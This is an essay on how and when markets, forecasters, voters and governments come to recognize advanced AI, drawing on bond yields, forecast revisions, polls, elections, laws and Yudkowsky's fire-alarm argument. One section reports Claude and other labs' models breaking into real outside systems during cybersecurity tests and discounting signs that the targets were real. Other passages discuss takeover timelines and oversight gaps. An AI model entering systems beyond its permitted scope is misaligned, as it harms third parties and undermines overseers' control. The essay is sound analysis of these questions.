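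The effect on interest rates also depends on when investors expect the danger. Suppose they came to believe that there was a 20% chance of extinction within five years and almost none after that. Every bond due in five years or more would lose about a fifth of its value. This would raise the yearly rate on a 30-year bond by only about three quarters of a percentage point, but the rate on a five-year bond by about 4.6 points. A sudden fear of this kind should therefore show up most clearly in five-year bonds, while 30-year bonds are more useful for detecting a risk that lasts for decades.

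Neither has shown a rise anywhere near that large that investors could plausibly attribute to AI. We can therefore be fairly confident that bond investors as a group did not expect extinction, or explosive growth that most people would share, within a few years. We can't tell whether they saw a modest chance of either, expected most of the gains to go to a few people, or had no opinion. The falls around the release of new models suggest that some investors had started to react to AI, but they are too small and too hard to interpret to establish a recognition date for the bond market.

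## What forecasters, voters and governments have recognized about AI

Bond yields can't show whether investors have considered transformative AI and dismissed it or have never thought about it. It is easier to learn what forecasters and the public believe, because forecasters publish their probabilities and pollsters can ask the public directly. But these beliefs aren't enough to date recognition, which depends on what people do.

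### Forecasts that were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

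| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
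| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both test scores, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was about 28 years too late. Todd had given that event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

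He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score can stay low for a long time and then climb quickly. The superforecasters' estimates of COVID-19 cases in March 2020 were too low for a similar reason.

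These misses are related, because if AI in general improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until AI systems far exceed human abilities. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later.

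The following February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that the measurable quantities in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the best score on a software test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. By February, both had also moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could fully automate coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

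Many other experts also moved their AI forecasts to later dates during 2025, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Wiblin (2026) recorded a video explaining why, but opinion had started to reverse by the time he published it. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, then shortened its forecasts in three steps. Kokotajlo moved his date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

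The November change was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. Even Kokotajlo, who had been the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds of this before 2029. The forecasters also saw a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

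Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was a report by METR, which tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

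METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation implies an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4 times. A figure near 1.2 would have been much less surprising, so a large change in the forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warned of possible modeling errors and could not determine why their earlier model had failed. They also want AI companies to pause, which is a reason for readers to be careful. But they had moved their forecasts later when progress seemed slower, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as people who always raise the alarm.

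Several others revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 2030. Many of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their revisions don't independently confirm it. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics. In July, before the METR report, Wiblin had found the evidence of faster progress less decisive than it looked, partly because AI still struggled with messy real-world work such as running a shop.

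### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans have become more worried about AI too. Negative views outnumber positive ones in all five surveys of randomly selected US adults compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). In 2021, adults who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. In June 2026, 52% told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned, and 9% that they were more excited. In September, 64% of adults and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

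Many people also say they fear for human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten it. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites another September poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% of Trump voters and the same share of Harris voters called this "almost certain to happen".

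The last figure is hard to take literally. Anyone who was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity would presumably call it the country's most important problem, yet *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that only 3% of voters did so in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll. Some people may think the disaster is far away or impossible to prevent, and others may have said AI would destroy humanity to express a general dislike of it.

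People can also worry about survival without expecting AI to escape human control. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

The Quinnipiac question about survival included no date, so a person could be very concerned and still expect nothing drastic for 50 years. Todd's comparison is better evidence on timing and suggests that ordinary people expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. Most people seem to have recognized that AI could be dangerous without recognizing how soon it might become very powerful.

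### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026, after campaigning on AI far more than in any earlier election. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight advocates regulation and has an interest in making the issue look important. But campaigns usually test their messages before paying to broadcast them, so the increase probably reflects real concern among voters.

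Hardly any of this was about transformative AI. The most common advertisements linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, but one in Montana featured Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

Few voters based their vote on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll before the election, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. After the election, a Republican pollster found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). By comparison, about 4 in 10 voters considered the economy the country's most important issue (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

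Some election results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI, because they may reflect the candidates' party instead. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost, but so did many Republicans without that backing. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats who opposed data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but party may explain those wins too.

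The local ballot measures are much better evidence, because voters were answering a direct question. Opponents of data center development won 40 of the 41. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

Voters can therefore slow AI down without believing that it will transform the world, for example by voting against a data center because of electricity bills. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms children, a concern that doesn't require that belief either. Worry about jobs is harder to classify, because it can be about anything from the loss of a few office jobs to the end of most paid work. About 8 in 10 adults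 in Labow's poll wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority, and about as many wanted it to keep AI under human control. Only the wish for human control clearly concerns what very advanced AI might do, and people can hold it without believing that such AI is near.

These worries could also lead to the wrong preparations. A town can lower its electricity bills by refusing a data center, but the company can build elsewhere, and the refusal doesn't make AI models safer.

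### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. According to Wiblin's episode notes, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

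The incidents show that models from several companies could get into systems they were not supposed to touch, and that some would continue despite signs that the targets were real. None of this shows that AI was trying to escape or seize power. In Anthropic's cases, human mistakes played a large part, and the models were doing the task they had been given. Before these incidents, much of the public argument about such behavior had been about what future models might do.

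In mid-September the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. President Trump rejected the idea and wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He feared that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). On 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee, according to the AI Futures Project.

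By 9 October, about ten weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, the White House had set up the Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group ordered a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting. Hashim and Irwin (2026) add in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Republican chair of a House committee now supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue".

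The incidents may not have caused all of these responses, because company leaders were issuing their own warnings at the time and an election was approaching. Most of the responses were preparations to study the problem, and by 4 December Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI (the most advanced models).

### Laws, bills and a six-week delay

Some states had acted earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law also takes effect in 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

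These laws would help officials learn about the next incident, but they mostly require companies to disclose information, not to stop or slow their work. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million. Todd puts Anthropic's revenue in September at a rate of about $65 billion a year, or $1 million every eight minutes.

In early December, Congress had three major proposals before it: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that the revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself, so its drafters were concerned with more than electricity prices. They also describe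 new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies.

Hashim expects a strong federal bill to pass in the first few months of 2027, but it would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would not apply until 18 months later, in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to have overtaken the best human researchers by then.

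Companies can act faster than Congress. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research further capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it wasn't a direct response to the summer's break-ins.

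The six-week delay marks a kind of recognition date, because a leading developer gave up time in a competitive race over concerns about what more advanced AI might do. But smaller experiments continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

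## How late broad recognition of advanced AI could come

By early December 2026, a few companies and governments had begun to act on warnings about advanced AI, but most investors and voters had not. They may start within months, or only after AI has changed the world a great deal.

### The fire alarm argument

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that recognition will come late in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He begins with an experiment by Latané and Darley in which students stayed in a room filling with smoke because the others did. A fire alarm would have got them out, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. Yudkowsky thinks alarms work because everyone knows that everyone else has heard them, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He predicts that no event will serve as an alarm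 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), because people will be able to dispute every sign of it until it exists.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that even the people building a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these examples because they are striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are this wrong. But they show that when an expert says a technology is fifty years away, it could still arrive in two or three.

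He also thinks AI researchers judge how far away AGI is by how difficult their own work feels. Their work always feels difficult, because companies pay them to work on whatever is still difficult. At one conference, he asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only two answered, though most of the panel had just agreed that AGI was very far off. One named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%. Within about six weeks, researchers had written a paper reporting up to 70%.

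A reader's comment under the essay uses a die to explain why forecasts may give no warning. Someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The chance on each roll is *p* = 1/20, so the expected number of rolls still to come is

1/*p* = 20.

This is true before the first roll and still true just before the last one. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that come at random, a sensible forecaster could say "20 years" every year until it arrives. But the die is a poor model of anything that improves steadily, and many forecasters moved their dates much closer in November 2026.

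Yudkowsky gives another reason people explain away impressive results. The first difficult-looking tasks that AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had improved, but also that chess requires less general intelligence than they had thought. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars as once-proposed signs of imminent AGI. AI has now done all of them, and none caused general alarm.

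### Concern without an alarm

Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that concern can build without an alarm. Events since then mostly support her. Yudkowsky expected heads of major research groups to mock fears of extinction until the end, but in September 2026 the leaders of the major AI companies called for slower development. Most American adults agreed that AI was moving too fast, and several states had already passed AI laws.

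AI is also easier to notice than earlier threats were. More than a billion people use it, whereas hardly anyone outside Wuhan could observe the coronavirus in January 2020. Companies have invested so much in AI that thousands of analysts follow it for a living. Neither fact guarantees that people will recognize what is coming, since many users try only free or older models, and investors can make money from AI without expecting it to transform the world.

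Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who say AGI is too uncertain to act on. They should imagine that everyone else shares their estimate of the odds and agrees that a certain policy is the right response. If the policy then seems reasonable, they were worried about other people's opinions rather than the odds.

By late 2026 this social obstacle had become much smaller, at least in the United States. The remaining obstacles were mostly practical. A company that delays a model may lose customers to its competitors, and a federal law needs votes and a president's signature. Yudkowsky underestimated how openly people would worry, but he may still be right that they will act late.

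### Evidence inside the companies

The public may also recognize advanced AI late because it can't see the most capable models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that companies will use their best systems internally first, above all to do the work of AI researchers, whose labor is scarce and valuable. A company that does this well could improve its AI faster than its competitors, and it might release fewer models to protect its lead. People who judge AI by the products they can buy would then increasingly underestimate what it can do.

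*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, gave some sign that broad recognition could come late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could believe that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. Including these and other recent models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. That difference is modest, so outsiders could already have known about most of the speedup. They still can't check the strongest evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

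Even specialists were surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized". But about six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times in a document accompanying its Claude Opus 5.5 model, so much of what METR added was confirmation from an outsider.

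People had a reason to wait for that confirmation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an AI company may gain from appearing to have astonishing technology. Campaigners who want a pause also have an interest in being believed. As with US warnings about Ukraine, such motives are a reason to give a claim less weight, but not to ignore it. But always waiting for an independent assessment adds months to the recognition lag.

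Governments know little more than the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that California's SB 53 requires developers to give officials confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data. Officials cannot independently verify the summaries. The law also leaves some important terms undefined, including how "extensively" a company must use a model before certain duties apply. By contrast, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in.

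### Counting the delay in doublings

How much harm late recognition does depends on how fast AI improves in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated for METR that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that doubling rate, a lag of *L* months multiplies the time horizon by 2^(*L*/3.6).

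The older trend was slower, at a little under two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months to show how much difference the slower rate makes.

| Recognition lag | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth | 27 hours becomes | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times | 48 hours | 1.3 times |
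| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 times | 86 hours | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 7 working weeks | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 100 times | 1.4 working years | 11 times |

A four-week lag, like the one stock investors had with COVID-19, would span only about a quarter of a doubling. A three-year lag, like the one between the GPT-3 paper and Nvidia's jump, would span ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth.

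The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the time left to prepare. Suppose serious disruption starts when AI can complete a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours, half the time. Nobody knows if this is the right threshold. Reaching that length from 27 hours would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. If people recognized the danger after a year, they would have about ten months to prepare.

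The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. If 3.6 months is off by up to 10%, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 70 and 170 during a two-year lag. The time horizons themselves are less certain. They could be 2.3 times too high or too low if there is a systematic error in the human times, which is equivalent to about four months of progress.

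A single measurement can mislead even an expert. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had scored about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. But the plausible range for that score was 5 to 66 hours, and the November score of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. METR had changed its tasks by then, so this is not a clean test of her forecast.

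### Why task length is only a rough guide

A tenfold increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 26 AI models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

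AI also does worse on ordinary work than on METR's tests. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them. This suggests a time horizon of around three hours or less, roughly a ninth of METR's figure. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, performance on OpenAI's everyday work would be nearly a year behind. Performance also varied widely by task, with the agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

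In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks the gap is much wider for work that has to be reliable. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by METR's tests are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress. Naam also found that the gap was growing, which would mean that people could recognize advanced AI later without missing as much.

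His comparison has weaknesses. He did not have METR scores for all these models, so he estimated them from an index that combines other tests. Some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic's models may be well ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Still, his argument is a good reason not to treat the table as a forecast of how fast AI will affect the economy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise cautions that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with measures such as how much code its researchers write.

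AI models are also weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had still improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

Weaknesses like this can make people complacent. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes a hypothetical AI that needs three abilities to match a human and acquires them one at a time. The first two keep improving while it lacks the third, so it is already far better than people at both when it acquires the third. Until then, a skeptic can truthfully say that AI can't do something any competent person can.

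AI's impact could also grow faster than its time horizon if AI speeds up AI research. After reading METR's report, Davidson was much more confident that AI would soon automate this research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. Companies may not have enough computing power to run all the experiments AI researchers could think of.

### Earlier predictions of when the world would wake up

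In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and the US government to have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The first prediction has partly come true, since members of both parties were discussing loss of control by late 2026. But the White House's Super Intelligence Force had begun by ordering a report on the risks, which is far short of a national project.

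In the *AI 2027* scenario, the public learns from a leaked memo in October 2027 that the leading company has a dangerous unreleased AI. In reality, METR published its findings about Anthropic's internal progress almost a year before that date, with the company's permission, so recognition is somewhat ahead of the scenario. But Mowshowitz calculates that AI's contribution to research is also several months ahead, so people may have no more time left than they do in the scenario.

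Yudkowsky predicted that any general panic would have little to do with the real danger and might be "set off by a Hollywood movie". The stock market fall after Citrini's fictional memo in February 2026 closely matched this prediction. So did some of the opposition to data centers, if we accept his view that electricity bills are trivial compared with extinction. But he was wrong to think that such fears would leave no room for more relevant ones, since lawmakers were also drafting rules for AI that can train its own successor.

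### Would people heed a warning event?

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, a signal that people agree means AGI is near, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The series of break-ins during tests in 2026 is the closest thing so far to a warning shot. Officials responded, but anyone who wanted to dismiss the incidents could blame the testers' configuration mistake.

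Yudkowsky doubts that a clearer warning would help much. His "law of continued failure" holds that a country careless enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number will not suddenly become competent when thieves steal the numbers. An institution capable of responding well would have fixed the problem earlier.

The ozone case is a counterexample, since the US government stalled for years and then helped negotiate an effective treaty. But DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for more capable AI. A warning shot is most likely to lead to a good response if someone has already worked out what to do.

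A hasty response to an accident could make things worse. If Congress required approval only before a model's release, companies could keep using unapproved models internally. Kwon and Casper found this weakness in a 2025 federal bill, which could be enforced only against systems that companies released externally. Stix and colleagues already expect competition to push companies toward releasing less. Such a law would push them further, and the public would see less of what AI could do.

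Suppose people recognize the danger in three months, Congress passes a law six months later, and its main measures apply 18 months after that, as they would under the draft SAFE AI Act. The whole process takes 27 months, or 7.5 doublings at METR's rate, and the recognition lag accounts for less than one doubling. If the process is this slow, preparing measures in advance would save more time than persuading people a few weeks sooner.

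One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that people respond to real fire alarms partly because they have practiced since childhood. Governments and companies could similarly agree in advance what they will do if a model passes a particular test. For example, they could agree to stop training until outside experts have examined the model. They could then act without first settling the argument about AGI. The agreement would work only if outsiders could see the test results, and a company under competitive pressure might still try to reinterpret them.

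### Signs of broad recognition

Broad recognition would show in what people do. The thresholds below are judgments, set well beyond anything that had happened by early December 2026.

| Sign of broad recognition | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Real interest rates on five-year bonds rise by several percentage points after news about AI | Bond yields had tended to fall slightly around new AI models |
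| At least one voter in ten names the dangers of advanced AI as the country's main problem | Between 1% and 3% named AI of any kind as their main concern |
| Several leading companies stop large training runs for months, even without a law | Anthropic had delayed one run by at least six weeks |
| Government experts can examine unreleased models and how companies use them | California received summaries that it could not verify |
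| Emergency measures take effect within weeks | Congress had passed no law on frontier AI |
| Many households change their savings or career plans because they expect AGI | Polls showed worry, but little about such plans |

Some of these signs could appear without broad recognition of advanced AI. Voters could name AI as their main problem because of job losses, and interest rates could jump because of government borrowing. Coordinated training pauses would be clearer evidence, because the companies would be giving up revenue over a danger that only more advanced AI poses.

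The signs need not appear in this order either. With Nvidia and Ukraine, insiders acted before investors because they had better information. If AI companies keep the strongest evidence to themselves, their decisions, or those of any officials they share it with, are likely to change before bond yields do.
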